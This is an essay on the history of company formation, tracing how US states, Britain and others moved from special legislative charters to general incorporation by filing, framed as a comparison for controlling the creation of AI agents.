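# From special charters to general incorporation: what the history of company formation suggests about controlling the creation of AI agents

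## What did a corporate charter grant, and why did each one need its own law?

A corporation is a legal person, which means the law treats it as able to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, separately from the people who own or run it. Until well into the nineteenth century, a corporation usually existed only because a legislature or a crown had created it by a special charter that named the company and set its powers. By 1900, founders in the United States and much of Europe could form one by filing papers with an official. This change raises the question of what can still control artificial persons once they are easy to create.

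AI agents have raised the question again. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions over many steps with little human direction. Many running copies of one AI model, called instances, can exist at once, and nobody needs a government's permission to start another. Some lawyers and legislators now propose to give agents legal standing through company law. Corporations are a natural comparison because governments once limited their creation and then stopped, and there is a long record of what followed.

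### What incorporation added to a partnership

Merchants could trade together without a charter. A few could form a partnership, and a larger group could set up an unincorporated joint-stock company, pooling money for shares under a private agreement. But courts did not treat such a firm as separate from its members, so all the partners had to join a suit by name to sue a customer. If one partner died, the partnership ended and the survivors had to settle with his heirs. If one went bankrupt, his personal creditors could force a sale of the firm's property to collect his share. If the firm failed, its creditors could take any partner's house.

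In June 1793 the Massachusetts legislature, called the General Court, incorporated David Sylvester, John Page, Timothy Parsons and their future associates to build a toll bridge over the Sheepscott River in Maine, then part of Massachusetts. The charter, printed in the General Court's *Acts, 1793*, let them sue and be sued as "the proprietors of Sheepscott river bridge" and sign as one body with a common seal. The Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 1813* gave the subscribers to the Baltimore and Strasburg Turnpike these rights and that of "succession", so the company would continue for the life of its charter even if shareholders died or sold their shares. Because the company owned the road, a shareholder's creditor could take his shares but not the road.

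Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, was less certain. The Sheepscott charter does not mention it. Courts generally presumed that members did not owe a corporation's debts unless the legislature had provided otherwise, as it sometimes did. Massachusetts held shareholders in manufacturing companies liable for company debts until 1830, and California kept a form of shareholder liability until 1931.

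In some cases, a charter was worth less to a business than one might expect. *Eighteenth Century Business Corporations in the United States* (Davis, 1917), which examines the surviving records company by company, describes a group of subscribers who contracted with New Jersey's bridge commissioners in February 1793 to span the Passaic and Hackensack rivers. They raised the money and built both bridges as an unincorporated company. They asked for a charter only in October 1795 and got a very simple one in March 1797, after opposition, hearings and the assembly's usual delays. They did need the state's permission to charge tolls, but their contract had given them that from the start.

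### One charter, clause by clause

In 1778 Elizabeth Drinker wrote in her diary that she had climbed three fences to get clear of the mud on the road from Philadelphia to Lancaster, and in 1787 a frequent traveller wrote that he had never found the road worse. A legislative committee reported in February 1792 that a proper stone road would cost more than Pennsylvania could afford, but that citizens seemed willing to pay for one if the state would incorporate them and let them charge tolls. The Assembly passed an act to do this in April. The act has about 6,000 words in 22 sections, and *The Philadelphia and Lancaster Turnpike Road Company* (Goshorn, 1985) goes through each section.

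The company's purpose was to build a single road between two named points. Its capital was 1,000 shares at $300 each, 600 for Philadelphia and 400 for Lancaster. No one could subscribe for more than one share on the first day, two on the second or three on the third, and no shareholder could cast more than ten votes in electing the managers. (The Sheepscott proprietors had the same ten-vote limit.) Once at least 100 people had subscribed for at least 500 shares, the governor would issue the letters patent, which created the company. When subscriptions opened in Philadelphia, 2,276 people signed up and paid $30 each, then drew lots for the 600 shares.

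The company also received powers over other people's land that no private contract could supply. Its surveyors could enter any land along the route, and its builders could dig stone and gravel from neighbouring fields, paying for the damage. One landowner, Robert McClenachan, sued a superintendent for laying the road over his land without payment, and lost in 1802. The judges reasoned that Pennsylvania's land grants had always included an extra 6 per cent of land for public roads, and that it made no difference that a corporation had built this one, since the legislature had deemed the turnpike "a matter of general and public utility".

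In return, the Assembly required the road to be fifty feet wide, with at least twenty-one feet bedded with stone or other hard material, and no steeper than four degrees at any point. It also required a milestone at every mile and a signpost at every crossing. The company would lose its privileges if it did not start work within two years and finish within seven.

The toll schedule set a rate for each ten miles, based on the number of horses pulling a wagon and the width of its wheels. Narrow wheels were charged more because they cut ruts, while wide ones packed the surface down. The toll for a four-horse wagon was fifty cents if its wheels were under four inches wide and eight cents if they were over twelve. The Assembly also tied tolls to profits. If the tolls did not support a 6 per cent dividend after two years, the company could raise them. If dividends reached 15 per cent after ten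 years, it had to lower the tolls until they yielded only 15 per cent.

A clever clause dealt with repairs. Any wagoner could complain about the road, and if a justice of the peace certified that it had been out of order for five days, the company had to stop collecting tolls until it fixed the road. The company lost income each day it delayed, and the state did not have to threaten its charter or wait for a trial.

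Bridge charters usually added a time limit. The Sheepscott proprietors could collect tolls for seventy years, after which they had to hand the bridge over to the state in good repair. The Charles River Bridge between Boston and Charlestown, chartered in 1785, was first given forty years. According to the record of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proprietors of Charles River Bridge v. Proprietors of Warren River Bridge* (1837), the company paid £200 a year to Harvard College, which had owned the ferry that the bridge replaced, and the bridge would belong to the state at the end of the term. On these terms, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Adams Family Correspondence, volume 7*, 87 shareholders, including John Hancock, took on the whole cost and risk of construction. In 1792 the legislature extended the term to seventy years because it had just authorised another bridge that might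 draw off traffic. Legislators did not always set a limit, however. The General Court made the proprietors of the Middlesex Canal a corporation "forever" on the same June day in 1793 that it gave the Sheepscott company seventy years of tolls.

Monopoly rights varied in the same way. New Jersey forbade rival bridges within set distances of the Passaic and Hackensack crossings. The Charles River Bridge charter included no such protection, and the omission ruined its shareholders' investment forty years later.

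### Why each company needed an act of its own

Founders had to petition for a charter because only the sovereign could create a legal person, and there was no general statute to file under. In England the sovereign meant the crown or Parliament, and after American independence the state legislatures took over the power. *From Special Privilege to General Utility* (Hamill, 1999) describes the charter as essentially a private bill, which set the company's authorised capital and permitted activities and sometimes granted a monopoly or the right to take land. Businesses had no separate procedure. Davis found that in New Jersey, until nearly 1840, the same legislative committees handled petitions from towns, churches, banks and manufacturers.

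Requiring a separate law made some sense for a turnpike, since someone had to decide the route and the tolls. It made less sense for a cotton mill, which did not need other people's land and charged no toll. Up to 1800 few manufacturers asked for charters, and Davis lists only eight manufacturing charters in all the states, against dozens for bridges and turnpikes. The system was also slow when a project crossed a state border. The company formed to bridge the Connecticut River at Cornish got its New Hampshire charter in January 1795 but did not get Vermont's until November 1797.

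Legislatures also had a political reason to keep this power. Butler (1985), in *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate Privileges*, treats charters as goods that legislators sold to the highest-bidding interest groups, with each legislature holding a near-monopoly within its borders. He concedes that his evidence is qualitative, and no one has a list of the prices paid. But the model explains why a legislature might prefer to keep granting charters one at a time rather than open incorporation to everyone, as the states later did with general incorporation laws.

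### What the state could do with a charter

A special charter was an entry control, a restraint applied when a company is created, and it also contained conduct rules, which bind the company afterwards. The simplest use of the power was to refuse a charter, which withheld the privileges of incorporation but didn't stop the business unless operating without a charter was unlawful. When Massachusetts denied a charter to the Essex Bank in Salem, Davis records that the bank operated without one. New York closed that gap for banking in 1804 by forbidding unincorporated companies to engage in it.

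Once a company existed, the main restraint on it was the purpose clause in its charter. The Massachusetts General Court's *Laws of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts* for 1814 incorporate the Hampden Cotton Manufacturing Company to make cotton and woollen cloth. A corporation had only the powers in its charter and those it needed to carry them out, and a court could refuse to enforce a contract that fell outside them. If Hampden's directors had opened a bank, they would have been acting *ultra vires*, "beyond the powers". A loosely drafted clause restrained a company less. In 1799 New York chartered the Manhattan Company to supply water to the city, but Aaron Burr had worked a clause into the bill that let the company use surplus capital in any lawful "monied transactions". It opened a bank within months, and Davis calls its accomplishments in supplying water insignificant.

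The state could challenge a company that abused or neglected its privileges through a suit called *quo warranto*, Latin for "by what warrant". If the court found that the company had broken the terms of its grant, it could declare the charter forfeit, which ended the company's existence as a corporation. English kings had used the procedure against towns, and Charles II used it to take the City of London's charter in 1683. Ohio's attorney general used it against Standard Oil in 1890.

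Time limits gave the state control over companies without requiring proof of wrongdoing. The Sheepscott charter became void if the proprietors had not built the bridge within three years. A company with a fixed-term charter had to seek renewal when the term ended, and could be refused. Congress let the charter of the first Bank of the United States lapse in 1811. Companies often came back sooner to ask for higher tolls or more time, and each request let the legislature renegotiate the terms. When the New Brunswick bridge in New Jersey cost more than planned, the legislature let its owners raise their tolls in 1796, and in exchange required a report every ten years and capped net proceeds at 15 per cent of what they had spent.

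All these powers had an effect only if someone chose to use them. Travellers complained for years about the state of the Passaic and Hackensack bridges, whose owners were earning more than 10 per cent a year. Davis suspects some of the complaints were really about the profits, but the New Jersey legislature consistently refused to weaken the company's position in any case.

### Dartmouth College and the power to amend

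Early legislatures assumed they could revoke the charters they granted. Connecticut shut down a New London trading company within a year of its founding in the 1730s. Pennsylvania repealed the charter of the Bank of North America in 1785 and restored it, on narrower terms, two years later.

In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature changed the charter of Dartmouth College. The original, a royal charter of 1769, gave control to twelve trustees who chose their own successors. The legislature raised the number to twenty-one, let the governor appoint the new trustees, put a board of overseers above them and renamed the college Dartmouth University. The old trustees sued William Woodward, the college's former secretary, who had sided with the state and kept the charter, the seal and the records.

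In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the college was a public body, which the state could manage as it managed a town, or a private one. Chief Justice John Marshall held that it was private, because its money came from donors and a government charter did not make it part of the government. The charter was a contract with the donors and trustees, and it bound the state as the crown's successor. The federal Constitution forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts, so the New Hampshire acts were void. Since a turnpike or a bank was at least as private as a college, the ruling protected business charters too.

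Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but noted that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. The power was then a term of the contract, and using it broke no promise. Davis found such reservations in the eighteenth century, but states widely adopted them after 1819. New York put a general reservation into its Revised Statutes in the late 1820s. In March 1831 Massachusetts made every later charter subject to amendment or repeal at the legislature's pleasure, so the clause no longer had to be written into each bill. Even then the state sometimes set a buyout price in advance. In 1834 the Massachusetts legislature required the proprietors of the Middlesex Bridge to surrender it as a free bridge whenever the legislature, or anyone acceptable to it, repaid the bridge's original cost.

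The Charles River proprietors had no such clause in their charter. In 1828 Massachusetts chartered the Warren Bridge, which started about 260 feet from theirs on the Charlestown side and became free to cross after a few years, and their toll income collapsed. They sued, arguing that the right to collect tolls for seventy years implied a promise not to destroy that income, and that the new charter therefore impaired a contract, as Marshall had forbidden. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1837, holding that in a public grant "nothing passes by implication". The company had a right to build a bridge and collect set tolls, but the legislature had promised nothing about competitors. The justices warned that if old charters carried unwritten monopolies, dormant turnpike corporations would ask the courts to shut down every railway line built beside their roads.

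## Why did American states replace individual charters with filing?

New York manufacturers had for twenty-six years been forming corporations without asking for a charter when the Supreme Court ruled against the Charles River proprietors in 1837. Under an 1811 act, they sent a government office a certificate describing their company, and the company came into existence when the office recorded it. The act was the country's first general incorporation law for manufacturers. Such a law lets anyone who meets set conditions form a corporation by filing documents. By 1860 most states had one, but their legislatures kept granting special charters, often for decades, and many founders still went to the trouble of getting them.

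### From one state to twenty-seven

*Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt 2017) traces the spread of general incorporation laws for manufacturers up to 1860. Hilt searched each state's annual volumes of new acts, its legal codes and its statute revisions. Legislators called the new bodies "joint stock companies", "associations" and "private associations and partnerships", so each act he found gave him more names to search for. Historians had mostly relied on a list that Hamill published in 1999. Hilt added eight acts to it: Ohio's of 1812, New Jersey's of 1816, Illinois's of 1824 and 1849, Michigan's of 1837, Georgia's of 1847, Missouri's of 1849 and Arkansas's of 1851.

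New York passed its law in 1811, while trade restrictions were keeping out foreign goods. After the Embargo Act of 1807, Americans began making things they had previously imported, and in 1809 and 1810 the New York legislature chartered 25 manufacturing companies, having chartered three in all its earlier years. The act offered much the same terms as these charters to anyone in a listed industry, capping capital at $100,000 and the company's life at twenty years. It had a precedent in a general law that had let religious congregations incorporate since 1784, and it kept that law's word for directors, "trustees".

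Hilt's additions to Hamill's list show that three states copied New York's law within thirteen years. All three later repealed their acts, New Jersey in 1819, Ohio in 1824 and Illinois in 1833, which left New York as the only state with such a law again. Without these additions, New York looks like an isolated case that other states began to imitate a generation later. Hilt found no figures on how many companies had used these laws, and he leaves the reasons for the repeals to later research.

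Pennsylvania came next, in 1836, with a law only for companies that smelted iron with coke or mineral coal. Michigan and Connecticut followed in 1837, and Connecticut's was the first that did not list the permitted industries. No more followed until 1846, when Ohio and New Jersey passed new laws. Six more states had joined them by the end of 1849, and another fifteen states and territories followed in the 1850s. Between 1845 and 1860 the share of Americans living under a general law rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90. By then 27 of the 32 states and organised territories had one.

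Even after passing a general incorporation law, a legislature could still grant special charters unless the state constitution banned them. Louisiana adopted the first such ban in 1845. Butler, working from a printed collection of state constitutions, lists eighteen more by 1875, for a total of nineteen of the thirty-seven states. Seven of them, including Iowa and California, had put the ban in their first constitution. New York adopted a weaker rule in 1846, which allowed a special charter when the legislature judged that a general law would not serve the company's purpose. The legislature used this exception often enough that in 1872 the governor was still asking for a stricter rule. Illinois and Wisconsin adopted qualified bans in 1848 and replaced them with complete ones in 1870 and 1871. Hamill dates most bans to the early twentieth century, which is hard to reconcile with Butler's account.

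### Two routes at once

Sylla and Wright (2013), in *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context*, counted 22,419 businesses that the states chartered by special act between 1790 and 1860, with authorised capital of at least $4.58 billion. (Authorised capital is the most that a charter allowed a company to raise.) Wright's *Early U.S. Business Corporations as Republics* puts the number formed under general laws at "some thousands more". So special acts created most American corporations before the Civil War, even though filing was available almost everywhere by 1860.

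Butler gathered counts from studies of single states and regions, which show how unevenly founders used the two routes.

| Place | Years | By special act | Under a general law |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, manufacturers | 1840–45 | 9 | 69 |
| New Jersey | 1847–57 | 68 | 64 |
| New Jersey | 1858–75 | 1,455 | 361 |
| Wisconsin | 1848–71 | 1,130 | 143 |
| New England, all companies | 1863–75 | 2,390 | 2,185 |
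| New England, manufacturing and mining | 1863–75 | 1,120 | 2,016 |

Manufacturers in New York and southern New England mostly filed. Founders in Wisconsin mostly did not, even though the state constitution directed the legislature to prefer the general law. Filing was even rarer in Pennsylvania. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2023), in *Democracy, Capitalism, and Equality*, report that fewer than a dozen companies organised under the state's 1849 manufacturing law in its first five years, while in 1855 alone the legislature passed 196 special bills to charter business corporations or amend their charters. Many of those bills were for kinds of business the general laws did not yet cover, but a good number gave companies privileges they could not get by filing.

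Founders kept petitioning mainly because of those privileges. A special charter could leave out the restrictions in general laws. It could let a company raise more capital, borrow more, mortgage its property, issue shares in exchange for land or machinery, or escape state and local taxes. Special charters also rarely mentioned directors' personal liability, which some general laws made strict. An act of the legislature impressed people being offered shares. And founders feared that a future legislature might tighten the general law for every company at once, whereas it would need a separate bill to change each special charter. In 1856 three New Jersey manufacturers that had already incorporated by filing got special charters instead.

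Special charters lasted much longer than historians used to think. James Willard Hurst, the legal historian whose work Hamill continued, believed they had all but vanished after 1875. Hamill's research team searched the session laws of every state that still allowed them and found 19,998 charters, for public bodies as well as businesses, granted between 1875 and 1996, mostly before the 1920s. In some states, special charters and incorporation by filing coexisted for more than fifty years.

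### What legislators did with special acts

Company charters were one of many kinds of favour that legislatures granted. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2016), in *States, Not Nation*, went through the 250 acts that Pennsylvania's legislature passed in its 1831–32 session and found that no more than about twenty applied to people in general. One act legitimated John Rutherford's two sons, another dissolved the marriage of Henry and Mary Ann Stille, and a third gave three veterans of the Revolutionary War a pension of $40 a year. Many others chartered transport companies, banks, fire companies, schools and charities.

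Politicians granted individual charters in return for support. Early nineteenth-century parties were loose factions that needed money and workers at every election, and state governments had few jobs to hand out. Legislators wanted to grant favours in their own districts without interference, so they seldom objected to one another's, and the bills often passed in large batches that hardly anyone read. Politicians out of power denounced the practice as corruption but did the same when they won.

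The value of a bank charter depended on how few there were, unlike that of some other favours legislators granted, such as divorces. In the 1830s, New York legislators under the Albany Regency, Martin Van Buren's political machine, granted fewer than a tenth of the petitions for bank charters in most years. According to Howard Bodenhorn's research, which Lamoreaux and Wallis report, the charters went to prominent local supporters, while lesser supporters got shares, often on credit, and quickly sold them at a profit. After the Regency fell, the new legislature opened banking to anyone who met set terms, and bank capital in the state rose from $16 a head in 1837 to $29 in 1860. In Pennsylvania, where legislators kept control of bank charters until 1860, the figure was $9.

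Some states tried to reduce corruption by requiring a two-thirds vote for each charter. One historian of New York's constitution thought this made the scandals worse, since petitioners now had more votes to buy. It is less clear how much any of this mattered to ordinary manufacturers. Butler treats the whole system as a market in privileges, but also quotes an economist who judged that incorporation was "purely perfunctory" for many companies. Lamoreaux and Wallis agree that ordinary charters were worth far less than bank charters.

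### Did hostility to privilege bring the change?

Historians have offered several reasons for the turn to general laws, and the simplest is that voters and politicians hated the favouritism of special charters. The Democrats who followed Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, campaigned against chartered privilege and liked to say that corporations have "neither bodies to be kicked, nor souls to be damned". If charters were favours to the well connected, offering them to everyone would end the favouritism.

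If the Democrats drove the change, states should have passed general incorporation laws when they controlled the legislature. Hilt checked which party controlled each legislature when it adopted its law between the late 1820s and the early 1850s. Democrats and their allies had a majority in 67 per cent of the upper houses and 57 per cent of the lower ones. But they held both houses in only 48 per cent of cases, so about half of these laws needed votes from other parties in at least one house.

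Democrats also disagreed about what they wanted. They controlled the legislatures of both Iowa and Wisconsin when those states passed their laws. Iowa's law of 1847 let any number of people, even one, form a company, exempt their own property from its debts and run it however they pleased. Hilt reads this as an attempt to make corporations so common that they would carry no privilege. Wisconsin's law of 1849 made shareholders liable for all the company's debts and gave each of them one vote regardless of how many shares they held, which Hilt reads as an attempt to restrain corporations. In New Jersey, Democrats passed a more attractive general law in 1849 but kept granting special charters while they held the legislature. Party feeling seems to explain what people said about charters better than what legislators did.

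### The debt crisis

In the mid-1830s, promoters in Indiana wanted the state to build a canal across its centre. To get votes, they added local projects for other districts, and people called the result the Mammoth Internal Improvement Bill. The state borrowed heavily to pay for the projects and defaulted in 1841. Seven other states and one territory also defaulted in the early 1840s.

Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that this crisis broke the system of special laws. They make the case in several papers, including Lamoreaux and Wallis (2020) and *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, and in a summary for the Cato Institute. In ordinary times, no faction would give up special favours while its rivals kept using them. The defaults discredited special laws, and states called conventions to rewrite their constitutions. Delegates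 in Indiana could see that the canal bill had passed because each legislator was looking after his own district. In the year before the new constitution took effect, the legislature had passed 550 acts, nearly all of them for particular places, people or organisations. In 1851 the delegates banned special acts on a long list of subjects, including corporate charters, and required all laws to be "general and of uniform operation throughout the state". Indiana was the first state to do this, and almost all the others eventually followed.

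The timing of the bans on special charters supports a link to the state defaults. The states that defaulted were Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Louisiana, Maryland, Michigan, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. On Butler's list, five of those eight had a complete or partial ban by 1851. Of the other eighteen states that existed in 1841, only New York and Ohio had one, and both had been in serious financial trouble. In some states the ban came before the law that replaced special charters, which left legislators no choice but to pass one. Louisiana's constitution came three years before its general law for manufacturers, and Iowa's and California's each came one year before theirs. Butler also notes that every state constitutional convention between the late 1840s and 1870 discussed the time and money that special charters consumed.

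The crisis explains less about the general laws. New York's act was thirty years old when Indiana defaulted, and Pennsylvania, Michigan and Connecticut had passed theirs before the defaults began. Pennsylvania later defaulted but did not ban special charters until 1873. Many of the general laws of the 1850s came from states that had neither defaulted nor banned special charters.

Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that a general law changed little without a ban on special charters, since favoured companies could still get better terms. They compare Ohio, which banned special charters in 1851, with New Jersey, which did so in 1875. In the ten years after the Civil War, Ohio formed 2.2 times as many corporations under its general law as New Jersey did by general law and special charter combined. The gap began to close after New Jersey's ban. If the 2.2 figure is a plain count, this evidence is weaker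 than it looks, because Ohio had almost three times as many people as New Jersey in the 1870 census, so New Jersey was forming more corporations per head.

A better argument for general laws concerns control. While each company had its own charter, a legislature could do little to regulate companies as a group, whatever conditions it had written into their charters. Legislatures also made exceptions when they could. When Pennsylvania passed a voter registration law in 1868, the Philadelphia Republicans held out until they got separate rules for their city. Once constitutions required general laws, a legislature could change the terms of one bank's charter only by changing them for every bank. Legislators could no longer choose which companies existed, but they could more easily make rules for all of them.

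### Competition between states

Butler argues that no legislature would voluntarily give up a profitable monopoly on charters, and that the general laws of the 1840s and 1850s did not require it to. These laws let legislators satisfy public opinion by offering small companies a restricted form of incorporation for a standard fee, while still selling special charters with better terms to companies that would pay more. Legislators could also be rewarded personally for passing special acts, whereas the fees under general laws went to the state treasury. Consistent with this argument, New York companies that filed under the 1811 act were smaller on average than those with special charters.

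Butler argues that the railway and a court case ended state legislatures' monopoly on charters. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Supreme Court let Virginia impose conditions on out-of-state insurance companies, because it did not regard selling insurance as interstate commerce. Lawyers concluded that a state could not keep out a company that was engaged in interstate commerce, so a firm could do business in New York with a charter from a cheaper state. In 1875 New Jersey passed a generous general law open to founders who lived anywhere, and amended its constitution to ban special charters, without the convention that earlier states had needed. Once companies could buy a charter in New Jersey, Butler argues, New York's legislators had little left to sell.

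If Butler's account is right, special charters should have lasted until about 1870 and then collapsed, even in states that did not ban them. Massachusetts stopped granting them shortly after 1875 with no constitutional rule forcing it to, and New York stopped at about the same time without the stricter rule its governor had wanted. These are Butler's best cases. But 27 states and territories had passed general laws before 1860, so *Paul* cannot be why states began passing them. The nearly 20,000 later charters that Hamill found also make the collapse look more like a slow decline. She attributes the survival of special charters mainly to the states' dominance over corporate regulation, which lasted into the early twentieth century, and attributes the charters granted to manufacturers and other private businesses to inertia in state law. Butler concedes that special charters remained the usual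 way to incorporate in Delaware until the late 1890s.

Cohn (2010), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters*, dates the competition between states earlier. In her account, the financial crisis and the corruption around charters pushed the worst-hit states into general incorporation. Their neighbours feared that local businesses would leave for states where they could simply file, so they followed, which put pressure on their own neighbours. Butler discusses a related finding by William Shughart and Robert Tollison that the adoption of general laws followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

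An S-shaped curve could come from states reacting to each other or from a shared cause, such as the debt crisis, that bunched the adoptions together. If adoption had tipped from state to state, a state would have been more likely to act once its neighbours had, and the states most exposed to losing business would have acted early. Neither prediction held in the cases easiest to check. New Jersey repealed its law in 1819 while New York, across the river, kept its own. Rhode Island and Delaware, tiny states surrounded by larger ones that had general laws by the 1850s, had not passed their own by 1860.

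### States that did without

Maine, New Hampshire and South Carolina also held out. Hilt found that charters were easier to get in these five states than in those that adopted general laws before 1860. Using Sylla and Wright's count of charters, he calculated that by 1840 the five had granted 0.117 business charters per 100 people, against 0.052 in the early adopters. Anyone who wanted a charter in Rhode Island could usually get one, so there was less pressure for a different system.

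Small states were generous with special charters partly because the capital was close and a businessman probably knew his legislator. Hilt also thinks competition played a part, though in the opposite direction from the one Cohn describes. Before the Civil War a company could not easily operate where it had no charter, but investors could put their money into a company in a neighboring state. A small state therefore had reason to grant special charters freely, which made a general law less necessary. Hilt doubts that the many companies already holding charters blocked a general law to keep out competitors, because they would have tried to block new special charters as well.

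He then tested several influences together, using data on 29 states. Geographically larger states and those with more newspapers per head were more likely to have adopted a general law by 1860, while population size made no difference. States on the Atlantic coast and those with a larger share of people in farming or commerce were less likely to have adopted one. Hilt suggests that farmers and merchants may have feared the effect of many limited-liability borrowers on credit. The effect of earlier generosity with charters became much weaker once he allowed for size and location. All these results are only suggestive, because they depend on the same five holdouts, a small number for an analysis with nine variables.

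The debt crisis is the best-supported explanation for the constitutional bans on special charters, because the states in financial trouble acted first and the record of Indiana's convention shows delegates linking the ban to the debt. Butler explains well why legislators kept both special charters and general incorporation available in the meantime, and offers a plausible explanation of why New York and Massachusetts later dropped special charters without being required to. The evidence that one state's change prompted others to follow is the weakest. None of these accounts explains the first general incorporation laws, which states passed between 1811 and 1824 mainly to encourage American manufacturing.

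### Who could not use the general laws

Six of the 27 general laws in force in 1860 were not open to everyone. Georgia's applied to "free white citizens of the State", though they could take in others as associates, which Hilt thinks was meant for investors from elsewhere. Maryland barred "free negroes and mulattoes" from forming corporations. In four other Southern states, a public official could turn founders down. Mississippi's governor could demand changes to a company's certificate or refuse it if he thought it expedient, and judges in Louisiana and Virginia had similar powers. Officials may have used this discretion only to check that the papers were in order, but they could also have used it to exclude anyone they chose, and founders had no right to approval. This made a law like Mississippi's closer to the old system of petitioning than the term "general law" suggests.

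The same states put unusually few restrictions on companies once they existed. Hilt counted the restrictions in each law, on matters such as boards, voting, debt and capital, and found an average of 4.6 in the South against 6 to 8.8 in the other regions. Southern legislators may have had less experience of corporations and so thought of fewer rules, but when Hilt compared states with similar numbers of earlier charters and similar lengths of time under a general law, the South still had far fewer rules about how companies governed themselves. He suggests that legislators who could control who formed a company saw less need to control what it did. He also suspects that the exclusions were about more than business, because a corporation gave its members a legal basis for meeting and holding property together, and Southern states restricted gatherings of black people without white observers.

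This kind of discrimination also affected churches, charities and clubs that wanted corporate rights, and it continued after the Civil War. Officials used charters to favour some groups over others, a pattern that Ruth Bloch and Naomi Lamoreaux examined in a 2015 study of voluntary associations. Lamoreaux and Wallis write that virtually anyone in the late nineteenth-century United States could form an organisation, but they add, citing the same study, that women still lacked many basic economic rights and that discrimination continued to limit the ability of black Americans and other disfavoured groups to form their own associations.

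## How did Britain, France and Germany open incorporation to all?

Between 1844 and 1870, Britain, France and Germany also stopped deciding case by case which companies could exist. Each government still had to decide whether shareholders should have limited liability, how much money founders had to raise and what a company had to publish. Britain opened registration in 1844 but withheld limited liability until 1855, and a year later it dropped most of its safeguards. France required official permission until 1867, then replaced it with rules on raising capital. Germany replaced its permission requirement with weak rules in 1870 and tightened them in 1884 after a crash.

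### The Bubble Act and after

Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, when London share prices were rising fast and promoters were launching many new companies. It banned acting as a corporation or issuing transferable shares without a charter or an act of Parliament. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Company Law Historical*, the directors of the South Sea Company had pushed for it. They were competing with the new companies for investors' money, and the South Sea Company's share price collapsed that autumn.

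Parliament repealed the act in 1825, during another boom, but Taylor (2002), in *Wealth Makes Worship*, a history of British attitudes to companies, argues that companies were in much the same legal position in 1840 as in 1800. Judges could still treat an unchartered company as illegal under the common law. Founders who wanted legal security asked Parliament for a private act or applied to the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. Between 1840 and 1844 Parliament passed 353 of the 527 bills that Taylor counted for railways, gasworks, harbours and similar projects, while the Board approved 11 of 19 applications. Many other companies traded as very large partnerships. By 1843 British companies of all kinds held about £210 million of investors' money, up from about £90 million in 1810.

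### Registration without limited liability

In the late 1830s Alfred Knowles, a shoemaker turned smuggler, and William Hole, a footman who also kept a small oil shop, ran the largest of several insurance frauds. Their Independent and West Middlesex Fire and Life Assurance Company occupied smart premises in Baker Street and offered better terms than its rivals. The gang took at least £100,000 from customers and used it to buy property, which they put in their wives' names.

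Victims of such schemes struggled to recover their money in court. Some promoters tried to avoid repaying investors by arguing that their own companies were illegal, and in 1837 a judge accepted this defence from the promoters of a gold-mining company. He thought that the more the courts discouraged these schemes, the better for the public.

In 1843 William Gladstone, as President of the Board of Trade, revived a parliamentary committee, which looked for a remedy. Some witnesses wanted an official to check that each company was genuine and had enough capital before it could trade. The committee concluded that such an official would be "as liable to be deceived as the promoters of the schemes", and might block good companies while approving bad ones. It recommended that every company should register and publish its details, so that investors could judge for themselves.

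Parliament adopted this plan in the *Joint Stock Companies Act* of 1844, whose preamble lists preventing companies that were not "duly constituted" among its aims. Partnerships with more than twenty-five members now had to register, in two stages. Provisional registration required only one promoter's signature and allowed the promoters to look for subscribers. For complete registration they had to file a deed of settlement, the contract that set out the company's constitution, and the company then became a corporation. It also had to file balance sheets that the public could inspect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Reform and Financial Development* (2016) describes the act as the first in Britain with more than fragmentary disclosure duties. Shareholders remained liable for all the company's debts, and for three years after selling their shares.

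Between 1845 and 1854 promoters provisionally registered 3,677 companies, but only 884 reached complete registration. These totals make the failure rate look worse than it was, because 1,520 of the provisional registrations came in 1845, most of them for railways, which got their powers from acts of Parliament instead. In the other nine years there were 38 complete registrations for every 100 provisional ones.

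The railway mania of 1845 complicates the claim that easy incorporation causes bubbles, because Parliament still had to approve each railway. In one week of October, promoters registered 92 railway schemes, and some promoters that year meant only to pocket the deposits. The new law may have helped them, since registering a scheme that Parliament had not yet examined cost almost nothing.

The publicity rules also worked badly. By 1850 the registrar was asking for three promoters' signatures instead of one, and for a tenth of the capital to be in the bank before anyone signed the deed. His assistant reported that the rules on balance sheets had almost entirely failed. Anyone had tried to collect a penalty under the act only once, and local magistrates had obstructed the attempt. The registrar blamed the number of magistrates with ties to company boards.

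### Limited liability, with conditions and then without

By the 1850s, British companies could already get limited liability from Parliament or the Board of Trade. In Ireland, since 1782, partners who took no part in running a business had been able to limit their losses without forming a corporation, though only 508 partnerships had used that law by 1853. The question now was whether every registered company should have limited liability as a right.

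Business opinion was almost evenly split. A royal commission collected 74 opinions from merchants, bankers, lawyers and others. Thirty-eight favoured a right to limited liability for companies, and 36 wanted officials to keep deciding which companies got it. Only two of the fifteen bankers supported the change. Taylor thinks the result was reasonably representative because the commission sent many of its questionnaires to chambers of commerce to pass on. In 1854 five of the eight commissioners signed a report recommending against the change. The next year the House of Commons voted for it by 121 to 40.

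Taylor thinks this happened more because people had lost faith in letting officials choose between applicants than because free trade overcame prejudice, which is how older histories explain it. Applicants complained that the Board of Trade's decisions followed no principle, and the army's failures in the Crimean War had made officials in general look incompetent. Edward Cardwell, who ran the Board, opposed general limited liability, but he disliked choosing between applicants and told the cabinet in 1853, "I heartily wish that the law was self-acting". MPs also had money at stake, as 157 of them had subscribed to railway projects by the end of 1845.

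Under the Limited Liability Act of 1855, a company needed at least twenty-five shareholders, who had to sign up for three-quarters of the capital and pay in a fifth of what they had signed for. Shares had to be worth at least £10. The House of Lords had insisted on these safeguards against fraud, but Robert Lowe, vice-president of the Board of Trade, got them repealed less than a year later, in 1856. He had also been writing leading articles for *The Times* in favour of limited liability.

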